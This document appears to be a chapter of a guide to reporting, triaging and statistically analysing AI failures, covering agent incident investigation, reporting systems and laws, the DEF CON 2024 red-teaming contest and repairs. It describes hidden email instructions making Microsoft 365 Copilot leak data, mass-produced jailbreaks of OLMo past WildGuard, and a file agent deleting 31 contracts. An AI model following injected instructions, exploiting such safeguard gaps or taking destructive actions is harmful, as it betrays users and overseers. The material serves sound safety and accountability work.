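| Session | Conversation number copied from the app |
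| Expected behaviour | A sauce without nuts |
| Location | United Kingdom |
| Already public? | No |

Now suppose the app sends the model only the five most recent messages, to save money, so the model never receives the one about the allergy. The model's supplier gets a report containing only the model's name and the customer's description. It repeats the conversation on its own website, which sends the model every message, and gets a sauce without nuts. The supplier may well close the report as a mistake by the customer. If the report also named the supermarket's app, the supplier could ask the supermarket exactly what the app sent.

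The version number matters just as much after the supermarket has corrected the app. Suppose it releases the correction as version 2.5 on 20 June, and another customer reports the same failure on 25 June. Customers update at different times, so the date of the report doesn't show which version she was using. Without the version number, the supermarket can't tell whether the correction failed or she hadn't updated the app.

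Even a careful expert can leave these details unclear. Longpre and colleagues print an example report about a way to extract part of a model's internal weights. Its system field lists GPT-3.5-Turbo, ChatGPT, the API and a testing site, but according to its description, the attack used features of the API and extracted weights from two other models. A patient reader would notice the mismatch, but software that sorts reports by the system field could send the report to the wrong team.

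### What an agent investigation needs

An AI agent acts through other software, so a transcript of what it told the user may leave out most of what it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from accident investigation and sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, contextual factors come from the task and its setting, and cognitive errors are observable mistakes in what the agent notices, understands, decides or does. The term "cognitive" doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person.

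When the translator's agent deleted 31 signed contracts, a system factor might have been an approval screen that didn't name the files. Contextual factors would include his vague request to clear "the old stuff" and a tool that deletes files permanently. If the agent assumed he no longer needed any file he hadn't opened for a year, that was an error of understanding. All three kinds of factor may have contributed, and each would need a different fix.

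Ezell and colleagues list what investigators would need to test such explanations. They distinguish what belongs in a report from what a developer should keep in case an investigator asks for it. The last column applies their list to the contracts.

| Information | In the report | Kept by the developer | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant parts, without personal details | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including its written reasoning | Whether the agent saw that some files were contracts |
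| System documents and access | Exact versions, settings and links to public documentation | Training details and a log of changes; access to the same version for serious cases | Whether a change to the agent affected how it chose files |
| Tool information | Each tool's name, version and permitted actions | Commands, replies, errors, and the state of the tool before and after | Whether the delete command always bypasses the bin |

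The agent's written reasoning can be especially useful because it may contain the false assumption that led to the deletion. But Ezell and colleagues caution that this text doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision. An investigator should therefore check it against the commands and the files.

Outsiders seldom get this information. In 2025 researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and public notices explained what had happened, but Ezell and colleagues could still only guess whether Copilot had wrongly attributed the instructions to the user or had identified them as untrusted and followed them anyway. The two failures could need different fixes.

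The developer may also delete the records too early. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's policy at the time, which was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules. Someone who accidentally deletes a contract may not look for it until a dispute with a client, possibly months later. Keeping everything for years would solve that problem, but the developer would then hold many people's private files and conversations. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent does something risky, such as handling money. It would be sensible to count permanent deletion as risky too.

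### Where a report can go

The developer is usually the best first recipient of a failure report because it can read the logs and change the system, but it has little reason to warn its competitors. The table compares the developer with three other recipients.

| Recipient | What it takes in | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Reports about its own systems | Check logs and repair the system | An incentive to warn others |
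| CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University | Security flaws in any system | Coordinate the affected companies and publish the flaw | A remit for ordinary failures such as a forgotten allergy |
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions and press coverage | Keep a searchable public record | The developer's logs |
| OECD's incident monitor | News articles | Show broad trends | The developer's logs |

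Someone who finds an attack that works on several companies' models should consider CERT, while a customer who gets a bad recipe from an app should start with the company behind it. The public databases are more useful to researchers and policymakers than to someone who needs a problem fixed.

Both databases depend heavily on journalists. The OECD's monitor is mostly automated and was adding about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* says the AI Incident Database probably undercounts because it relies on media reports. Few journalists would cover a near miss, such as an unsafe recipe that a customer threw away, yet near misses may be the largest group of incidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital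 study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

Press coverage also leaves out causes. Ezell and colleagues describe two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle and similar injuries, one after the vehicle braked unexpectedly and the other after it misread a stop sign. A database that records only the type of accident and the harm would put both in the same category, even though they require different fixes.

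Companies could fill these gaps, but McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that they fear lawsuits. A detailed account of how a product hurt someone would help that person's lawyer. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database so that companies and governments would contribute to a shared record, but says this hasn't happened as he hoped. He recommends that a company's lawyers turn its incidents into engineering requirements without increasing its liability.

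That might get a dangerous product repaired, but it wouldn't help other companies if the lawyers kept the evidence private. It could also discourage record-keeping. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms sometimes document less when they expect a court to see the records. MITRE offers a partial alternative, a site where companies can confidentially report attacks on AI systems and other malicious uses of AI.

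### What companies tell investors

Public companies also have to tell investors about important events and risks, so their filings might supply missing details. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested this in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, published in Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence. They took 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and could match 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special-event filings from the following 12 months.

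| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A description of the incident itself | 4 |
| Only a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Companies thus disclosed only seven of the 307 incidents (2.3%) in any specific way. The general language was often only loosely relevant. It covered both the technology and the harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and just one of the two in the other 194. For example, a filing might warn about self-driving cars in general without mentioning the relevant kind of harm.

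The few disclosures mostly followed financial losses or formal legal action. Reported effects included about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit. Companies disclosed two of the 42 incidents that the researchers rated severe, one of the 50 rated moderate and four of the 215 rated limited. Seven disclosures are too few to show whether severity affects disclosure.

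The main result looks robust. The researchers read the complete filings for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no disclosure that their search had missed. That sample is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 7%, and even at that rate, around nine in ten incidents would lack a specific disclosure.

The result doesn't show that the companies broke the law or hid anything. Securities law covers what matters to investors, and an incident can hurt someone badly without affecting the finances of Alphabet or Meta, which together account for more than half of the sample. Companies may also have discussed incidents on their websites or in the press, where the researchers didn't look. Every case came from the AI Incident Database, so the 2.3% doesn't cover failures that never became public.

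### Designing a public reporting system

A government that wants fuller information has to create a system for collecting it. Wei and Heim break the design into seven choices. The most important is the goal, because learning from failures and holding companies to account call for different decisions on the other six. The entries below draw on their review of nine industries and describe common tendencies, with exceptions.

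| Choice | System for learning | System for accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Prevent the next failure | Correct or punish past failures |
| Who reports, and to whom | Many kinds of people, to a body that can't punish them | Companies and the public, to a regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety and rights problems; security flaws with more care about publication | Whatever the law lists |
| How close it came to harm | Hazards and near misses as well as harm | Usually serious harm |
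| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Confidential or anonymous | Known to the regulator |
| What happens next | Shared lessons | Audits, orders or penalties |

Because the threat of fines discourages voluntary reports, Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems, as aviation has. But a confidential scheme for American railways, modelled on aviation's and also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of 800 companies, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers compete fiercely and guard technical details, so a voluntary scheme for AI could fail in the same way.

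Mandatory reporting has had some measurable success. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The wording of these laws also mattered. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about breaches.

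CSET proposes combining three reporting routes. Companies would have to report certain incidents, professionals and organisations could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own easily accessible route. CSET also wants common definitions and an independent board to investigate significant incidents. It bases the proposal on incident reporting in health care, transport and cybersecurity. In health care, for example, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare.

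Combining the three routes makes sense because each group sees different failures. A law could require the file agent's developer to report a serious loss of data. An engineer who stopped a similar deletion during a test could use the voluntary route, and the translator could use the public one. The three routes might produce three reports of one event, so the system would need a way to link them. Reporting requirements can also overlap, as they do in American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 of them, including some duplicates.

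Several American organisations support a national database of AI incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). McGregor would start with security incidents, because governments already know how to collect those and companies are less resistant to reporting them. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the main terms and seek a path to federal reporting. Starting with security is politically realistic, but it would leave out the peanut sauce and deleted contracts cases.

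### Legal duties and deadlines

Wei and Heim found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specifically for general-purpose AI. China requires providers to give users a way to report problems and to tell the government about illegal content. New York has since completed a law, the RAISE Act. The table lists the main European and American rules.

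| Rule | Who reports what | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories report serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Five days for a breach and 15 for serious harm, from when the company becomes aware |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents | National regulators | A first report can be incomplete |
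| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind, report certain safety and security incidents | The state government, which also has to provide a hotline for the public | Passed in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models must have reporting processes | DIGIT, a new state agency, monitors incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The code's deadlines are taken from a report by The Next Web, which notes that the code's safety chapter has applied since August 2025. New York's start date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has moved the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A provider should check the amended Act to see when Article 73 applies to its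 own system.

This summary doesn't replace the legal text, so before an incident a company should copy the exact trigger, deadline and recipient of each rule that covers it into its incident plan. The plan should also name the person who decides when the reporting period starts. If the law allows it, the company should send a first report before it understands the cause and add the details later.

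A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident does not make the company discover it sooner. OpenAI identified the breach of the Australian government portal about two months after it happened, and a five-day deadline would have started only then. A report under the EU code also would not necessarily inform the public, because it goes only to the authorities.

All these rules also omit many failures. McGregor notes that the EU and Californian duties cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases. The customer who threw away her recipe suffered no harm, so her report wouldn't trigger the EU code's duty. The wiki incident didn't clearly fit the code's categories either, although OpenAI's voluntary framework now covers such cases.

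In an October memo, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York's law also misses whole groups of systems because it defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. A cheaper model can still do serious damage if someone turns it into an agent and gives it a browser, a bank account or control of a computer. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that AI models anyone can download and run could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads from one device to another.

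The developer of a downloadable model can't see what people do with copies on their own computers, so a law that relies on the developer to report incidents will miss those. Matias and Zhang want the rules to take account of an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, and to collect reports from everyone in the chain between the developer and the user. The supermarket could then have to report its assistant's failures even though another company built the model.

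Wider rules would cover many small companies, and Wei and Heim warn that a threshold set too low can overwhelm a regulator with useless reports. Matias and Zhang would reduce the burden of reporting on companies. They also call for common standards for the contents of reports and later investigations, and for declaring conflicts of interest, because they think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. Reducing the burden won't remove that reason, so New York would also need a way to find unreported incidents, such as accepting reports from users and employees and comparing them with the companies' own.

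## Reproducing, rating and counting reports

By now the supermarket has a queue of reports from testers, customers and clerks. Some describe the same flaw, some are mistaken and a few are urgent. Sorting them is called triage. The supermarket can also analyse the reports together to estimate things that no single report shows, such as the number of undiscovered flaws.

### Triage

Someone should skim each new report for immediate danger. If a customer writes that her guest is in hospital, someone should respond before checking whether the report is a duplicate. The other reports can go through four steps: merging duplicates, reproducing the failure, rating its severity and assigning it to a team.

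Staff should merge duplicate reports first, to avoid repeating the other steps. Two reports are duplicates if one fix would resolve both, so the reports of invented refund rules for saffron and vanilla are probably duplicates. Staff can only guess at the cause at this stage, so they should link the reports and keep all of them. The vanilla report may turn out to have a different cause, and staff will want to know how many people reported each flaw.

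Totals depend heavily on what staff count. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find security flaws in mobile apps, agents triggered a flaw in 77 test configurations, but these came to only 19 distinct vulnerabilities.

To reproduce a failure, staff repeat the conversation on the same version of the model with the same settings. For an agent that deletes files, they should use a copy of the folder. If the failure occurs again, they can change one detail at a time to learn what causes it.

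Severity depends on how bad the harm could be, whether anyone can undo it, and how many people it will reach. Here are three invented cases from the supermarket.

| Report | Failures in repeats | Monthly conversations where it could happen | Expected failures a month | Possible harm | Who repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented refund rule | 3 of 5 | 500 | 300 | A wasted trip and the price of a jar | Team that runs the policy search |
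| Rice left out overnight called safe | 3 of 150 | 3,000 | 60 | Food poisoning | Team that writes the assistant's instructions, with the model's supplier |
| Allergy forgotten in a long conversation | 20 of 20 | 40 | 40 | Death | App team, because the app drops old messages |

The refund rule comes last when these are ranked by possible harm, but it would come first if the supermarket ranked them by expected failures. The figure of 300 is also rough, because three failures in five repeats are consistent with a true rate from about 15% to 95%.

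Each report needs a named owner who can change the relevant part of the system. Triage staff will make mistakes, so someone should check a sample of their decisions. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), experts audit a sample of the vulnerabilities that software has reported, to estimate how many are false. The supermarket should audit rejected reports as well, since a wrongly rejected report may never be reviewed again.

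### Why one failed attempt proves little

A language model's output is partly random, so the same messages can get a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on another. If a member of staff repeats the customer's conversation about overnight rice and the assistant correctly warns her not to eat it, that single result is not enough reason to close the report.

If a failure has probability p on each attempt, the probability of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

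1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure has a 2% chance of occurring on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in 50 attempts is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). Reaching 95% takes 149 attempts.

| Chance of failure per attempt | Chance that three attempts all miss it | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 5 |
| 10% | 73% | 29 |
| 2% | 94% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 2,995 |

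The same formula shows how high the failure rate could be when a run of attempts produces no failure. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p of about 3/n. The rate could still be as high as 6% after 50 attempts with no failure, and 2% after 150. "No failures in 50 attempts" is therefore a more useful note on a report than "could not reproduce".

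These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and match the customer's conditions. If the app drops old messages, a thousand failure-free attempts on the supplier's own website don't show whether the failure occurs in the app.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switch between refusing and answering when given the same prompt repeatedly. Testing each prompt once put 7.6% of prompts in the wrong category. The paper recommends at least three attempts per prompt when comparing models, and ten or more before deciding whether to deploy one. Those numbers are reasonable for finding out what a model usually does, but far too small for finding a failure that occurs in 2% of attempts. Lowering the temperature reduced the average rate of switching from 19.4% to 7.8%. Staff should use the customer's temperature setting, because lowering it to get tidier results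 may hide the failure they are looking for.

Very rare failures still matter in a popular product. A failure with a one in 100,000 chance per conversation would almost certainly not appear in 1,000 test conversations, but it would occur about ten times in a million real ones. To predict such failures, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each test prompt's probability of producing the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the highest probabilities to a larger number of prompts. Their method could predict behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

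### The DEF CON event of 2024

Since retesting takes so long, a developer might ask the people who send reports to do more of it. The organisers of the DEF CON contest tried this in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes the contest from the judges' side. Over two days, 495 people tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, along with WildGuard, a second model meant to stop harmful requests and answers. The contestants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. Researchers from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged the reports as a company's own review panel would.

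Contestants had to show that OLMo behaved in ways that its published model card ruled out or did not mention. The organisers made this easier by writing a card with few details and deliberately lofty claims. AI Village, the group behind the event, announced beforehand that one bad answer wouldn't be enough, because nobody expects a model to be right every time. Contestants needed a representative set of prompts and a statistical argument. Those who disagreed with the panel could appeal to independent experts.

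AI Village's *Rubric* had judges grade reports on whether the behaviour violated the card, whether a published evaluation already covered it, and whether the evidence was sound. The organisers worried about getting too many reports to handle, so they let judges reply with a short code for the three grades. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* gave contestants a simpler rule of thumb, which was that the panel would pay for any report that made it change the documentation.

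Most contestants tried to get past WildGuard, and many sent in a single prompt that had worked. The panel returned most reports at the first stage of review, usually because they contained one example of a known kind of failure. The organisers explained in AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* that if a model behaves well 99% of the time, finding a failure takes only about 100 guesses on average.

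After half a day of judging, the organisers raised the main bounty tenfold to $500 and added a $50 bounty for a single valid prompt. They then reassessed every report and paid more than 20 of the $50 bounties. Most went to jailbreaks, which contestants could easily mass-produce, so the organisers stopped accepting jailbreaks for the $50 bounty.

One contestant, whom McGregor and colleagues call the "security engineer", was frustrated when the panel rejected his single prompts and again when it excluded jailbreaks. After several discussions with the judges, he produced more systematic evidence and earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. That is plausible, but it is the judges' interpretation of one person's behaviour.

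Colin Shea-Blymyer won the prize for the best single report, as he recounts in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. He had already earned a bounty with a jailbreak that used several languages. The next day, the organisers began requiring English because the judges had struggled to grade answers in languages such as Japanese and Korean. Shea-Blymyer then noticed that the model card didn't mention legal advice. He asked OLMo to summarise laws that didn't exist, including a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", and it described them confidently. He sent the judges eight such prompts with success rates for each. They asked for 20, so he wrote 12 more. The Allen Institute added a warning about professional advice to the card.

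The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. In Shea-Blymyer's example, a card states that the model will refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. If a tester gets two bad answers from 20 questions, the model seems to refuse only 90%. But a model with a true refusal rate of 95% would give two or more bad answers about 26% of the time. Twenty bad answers from 200 questions would be much stronger evidence, because the same model would give 20 or more well under 1% of the time. OLMo made up laws so often that 20 prompts were enough to show the problem.

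The judges also had to decide what counted as harmful, which sometimes depended on why a person might be asking, or on the law and customs where they lived. Partway through, they discovered that the system didn't block requests that WildGuard flagged. It passed them back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo could ignore. This made jailbreaks easier than the judges had expected, and many of the reports reflected it. The contestants couldn't tell whether they had found a weakness in either model or in the connection between them.

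McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review, and according to CSET, the judges worked nonstop all weekend. To save time, they fully reviewed only the reports that passed quicker checks. They also had a log of every prompt and answer, so contestants couldn't mislead them by submitting only the failures. Spot checks revealed that several reports made arguments that the contestants' own data didn't support.

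For future events, McGregor and colleagues recommend a report template, public examples of successful reports, and a reputation system to filter out unreliable contestants. The improvement they rate most highly is letting contestants label each answer by hand, for example as safe or unsafe. They also advise companies to consider forbidding any model use they lack the expertise to judge. A company without lawyers to assess reports about legal advice could have its model refuse to give legal advice.

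A developer of a consumer product would find triage harder than these judges did. It could receive 200 reports in a day, from people with much more varied concerns than a room full of hackers, and it couldn't talk to most of them in person. Requiring systematic evidence is a good way to test a claim about how often a model refuses toxic questions. But if an agent has permanently deleted someone's only copies of 31 contracts, the developer shouldn't wait for 19 more examples before responding.

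It is also unclear how much the new warning helped. McGregor and colleagues write that it makes responsible users substantially less likely to repeat known incidents in which lawyers cited invented cases in court. They didn't measure this, and lawyers who cite cases without checking that they exist probably don't read model cards. The warning may be more useful to companies that build products on OLMo.

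### Why reports are not rates

Suppose the supermarket gets 120 reports of bad recipes in a week. There were 12,000 bad recipes if customers report 1% of them, but only 2,400 if they report 5%, so we can't tell from the count alone how many there were.

Drug regulators have the same difficulty. Patients and doctors can report suspected side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor* antidepressants notes that the FDA's database has no reliable count of the people who took each drug, so researchers can't use it to calculate how common a side effect is. Publicity also prompts people to report well-known side effects, which researchers call notoriety bias.

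Publicity can greatly increase the number of reports. New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine in 2017. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted reports of suspected reactions before and after the press covered patients' complaints. Reports averaged six a month before any coverage and 79 a month while television news was running stories about the switch, then fell back to about their original level. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television stories had mentioned, rose from an average of 0.4 a month to 24.

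MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects feel worse or blame the medicine for ordinary symptoms. Some patients may also have had symptoms all along and learned from the news that they could report them. Reports can't show which explanation is right, but either could explain the increase even if the medicine had become no more dangerous.

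Publicity can raise the number of reports about an AI product even while failures are falling. In this invented example, a newspaper writes about the supermarket's bad recipes in the same week that a repair halves their number.

| Week | Bad recipes | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair and the article | 12,000 | 1% | 120 |
| Just after both | 6,000 | 4% | 240 |
| Two months later | 6,000 | 1% | 60 |

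A manager who sees only the last column will think that the repair made things worse, and later that something else fixed the problem. To avoid this, the supermarket can have staff read a random sample of conversations each week and count the bad recipes themselves.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

A red team's findings don't show how much the team missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a lack of identified risks doesn't mean the risks are low, especially if the testers had limited access or resources. A developer can roughly estimate how many failures remain unfound by having two teams test the same system separately and comparing their lists.

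Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and the other finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 flaws, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws in the system, its 30 findings imply a total of 100:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams know of 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 flaws, which leaves an estimated 42 that neither has found. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes using this method, the Lincoln index, on ordinary software. One group of reviewers finds security flaws but leaves them unfixed, to see how many of them a second group finds.

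The method assumes that the teams work independently, that the system stays the same, and that every flaw is equally easy to find. The last assumption is almost certainly false. For example, the system might have 66 easy flaws and 132 hard ones. If the first team finds 32 easy flaws and 8 hard ones, and the second finds 24 and 6, they would have 12 flaws in common on average. The estimate would still be 100, although the true total is 198.

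Evidence from web browsers suggests this problem is real. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found that people were significantly more likely to rediscover some types of vulnerability in Chromium and Firefox than others. They also rediscovered severe vulnerabilities more often. If AI flaws follow the same pattern, the flaws both teams miss will tend to be less severe.

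The estimate can also be too high. If the supermarket asks one team to test refunds and the other to test recipes, they will have few findings in common however few flaws there are. When the overlap is small, the estimate also depends heavily on which findings are judged to match. If a stricter judge accepts only eight of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 100 to 150. The supermarket should therefore give both teams the same briefing and the same version, keep them apart, and treat the estimate as a reason to continue or stop testing rather than as a measurement.

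### Comparing one version with the others

Suppose the developer of the file agent has 600 reports about its newest version, 30 of which concern deleted files. It also has 4,000 reports about other versions, 40 of which concern deleted files. Drug safety researchers would compare the two sets of reports with a reporting odds ratio.

| | Deleted files | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Newest version | 30 | 570 |
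| Other versions | 40 | 3,960 |

The odds ratio is (30/570) / (40/3,960), or about 5.2. The odds that a report concerns deleted files are about five times as high for reports about the newest version as for reports about the others.

Chance could explain some of the difference. The standard 95% interval is found by taking the natural logarithm of the ratio, adding and subtracting 1.96 × √(1/30 + 1/570 + 1/40 + 1/3,960), and converting the results back from logarithms. This gives a range of about 3.2 to 8.4. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of two cancer drugs, treats a side effect as a signal if it has at least three reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1. The deleted files meet both conditions, with 30 reports and a lower end of about 3.2.

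The developer can use this ratio without knowing how many people use each version or how often they report failures. If users of the newest version are twice as likely to report any failure, both numbers in the top row double and the ratio stays the same. But the method assumes that whatever changes people's willingness to report one kind of failure changes it equally for the other kinds. An article about deleted files could violate this assumption by doubling the 30 without affecting the 570.

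Improvements elsewhere can also distort the ratio. If the newest version had half as many other problems, the 570 would fall to 285 and the ratio would rise to 10.4, even though the agent was deleting no more files than before. The developer should check whether deletions have increased or other complaints have decreased.

Staff should merge repeated reports from the same person before calculating the ratio. They also need a rule for reports that mention several problems. *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* avoids double counting by putting a report that mentions both the side effect of interest and another one only in the first column.

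A developer that compares 100 kinds of failure this way should expect two or three false signals by chance. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, warn that misinterpreting such results has caused unjustified alarm and hidden real signals among false ones. A high ratio is a good reason to read those 30 reports and test the newest version, but it doesn't prove that the version is at fault.

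### Testing reports as they arrive

A developer that waits for a few thousand reports before analysing them will let some failures continue for months. Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting", in which an organisation collects people's experiences of one system, analyses them continually and acts when they form a pattern.

Dai and colleagues contrast two American databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which has to respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from analysing the complaints together. Health officials use the vaccine database, VAERS, to look for side effects that people report unusually often, and have discovered several that way.

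Analysing reports repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer runs an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate after each of ten equal batches of reports, its chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. The US drug regulator, the FDA, often corrects for this by using a method designed for repeated analyses, according to *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022).

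*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) adapts such methods to find groups of people whom a system harms more than others. The supermarket might worry that customers who use its app in a language other than English get more unsafe recipes. Suppose these customers make up 10% of the total, and the supermarket decides to raise an alarm if there is good evidence that they send more than 20% of the reports about unsafe recipes, twice their share.

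One of the tests resembles a series of bets. In a simplified version, the supermarket starts with an imaginary £1. It multiplies its money by 1.8 whenever a report comes from this group and by 0.8 whenever a report comes from anyone else. If the group sends exactly 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the money does not grow on average. If the group sends every second report, the money grows by 44% with each pair of reports and passes £10 after 14 of them.

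The supermarket raises the alarm at £10. If the group's true share is 20% or less, the chance of ever reaching that amount is at most one in ten, however often the supermarket checks. To watch ten groups at once with the same overall risk of a false alarm, it has to wait for £100, which takes 26 reports. For 100 groups it has to wait for £1,000, which takes 38 reports. In Dai and colleagues' version, the size of the bet changes as reports come in.

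An alarm shows only that a group sends a large share of the reports. To conclude that the group suffers more harm, the supermarket has to assume something about how readily its customers report harm. If these customers are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average customer to report a given harm, their risk is at least 2 / 1.25 = 1.6 times the average. If they are twice as likely to report it, the alarm is no evidence of extra risk.

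Dai and colleagues ran their tests on the real sequence of VAERS reports about myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. With the threshold set at twice a group's share of vaccinated people, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Researchers later confirmed that young men were most at risk. But Dai and colleagues already knew which side effect to look for, and officials watching hundreds at once would have needed stronger evidence.

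Dai and colleagues also simulated reports from people who had been refused a mortgage by three large American lenders, to see whether the tests would find groups that lenders often rejected despite their healthy finances. When applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to report, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 638 reports with a threshold of 1.2, and after about 16,400 with a threshold of 1.8. They therefore suggest starting with a low threshold and raising it. A faster test was less reliable. In one simulation where people with poor finances reported most, it flagged groups whose risk averaged only 5% above normal.

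These tests can't detect dishonest reports, so an organised campaign could trigger a false alarm. Dai and colleagues also doubt that every organisation would act on a real one. A developer knows when it changed the system and can repair it, but it can also ignore the results or keep them private. An outside group can publicise them, but it has little information beyond the reports and may run out of money. An organisation that buys the system, such as a hospital that uses an AI scribe, can press the developer for a repair and meanwhile change how its own staff use the product. Whoever runs the analysis should write down beforehand which results will require action and who must take it.

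## Changing the system and checking the change

The supermarket now knows that its assistant forgot the customer's allergy because the app sends the model only the five most recent messages. It still has to choose and test a fix.

### Choosing a repair

The table compares seven kinds of repair. The speeds are rough estimates, and anything that requires customers to update a phone app takes longer.

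| Change | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to the previous version | Hours to days | Everything the update changed | Loses the update's improvements and brings back old flaws |
| Edit the model's standing instructions | Minutes to hours | Every conversation that uses them | Can make unrelated answers worse; the model may not follow them |
| Add a filter | Days to weeks | Whatever the filter recognises | Blocks some harmless requests |
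| Restrict a tool | Hours to days | Every use of that tool | Prevents legitimate uses too |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | May extend to cases nobody reported | Can change behaviour elsewhere |
| Change the interface | Days to weeks | People who notice the change and act on it | Adds steps, which people learn to click through |
| Withdraw the feature | Hours | Everyone who uses it | Users lose the parts that worked |

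OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones. The safeguards can also hinder harmless users, so OpenAI lets people retry a prompt on a less capable model.

Neither instructing the model to respect allergies nor retraining it would fix the failure in the allergy report, because the model never receives the message that mentions the allergy. Returning to version 2.3 of the app, which sent whole conversations, would work, but customers would lose the screen-reader support added in version 2.4.

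The supermarket can release version 2.5 in six days. At 40 unsafe recipes a month, about eight more customers would get one before then, and any of those recipes could kill someone. So that afternoon the supermarket sets its server to stop the assistant from giving recipes in conversations of more than five messages. This annoys many customers who have no allergies, but it takes effect on every phone without an update. After version 2.5 comes out, the supermarket should keep the restriction for anyone who still has version 2.4.

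Staff propose three permanent repairs. The app could go back to sending whole conversations, which costs more. It could send the last five messages plus any earlier one that contains a word from a list, such as "allergic" or "intolerant". Or the assistant could leave nuts out of every recipe.

### Turning the report into a regression test

A regression test is a stored test, often made from a past failure, that a developer reruns on every new version. The supermarket can build one from the allergy report in four steps:

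1. Keep the original conversation, without the customer's name, along with the settings and a rule for what counts as a failure.
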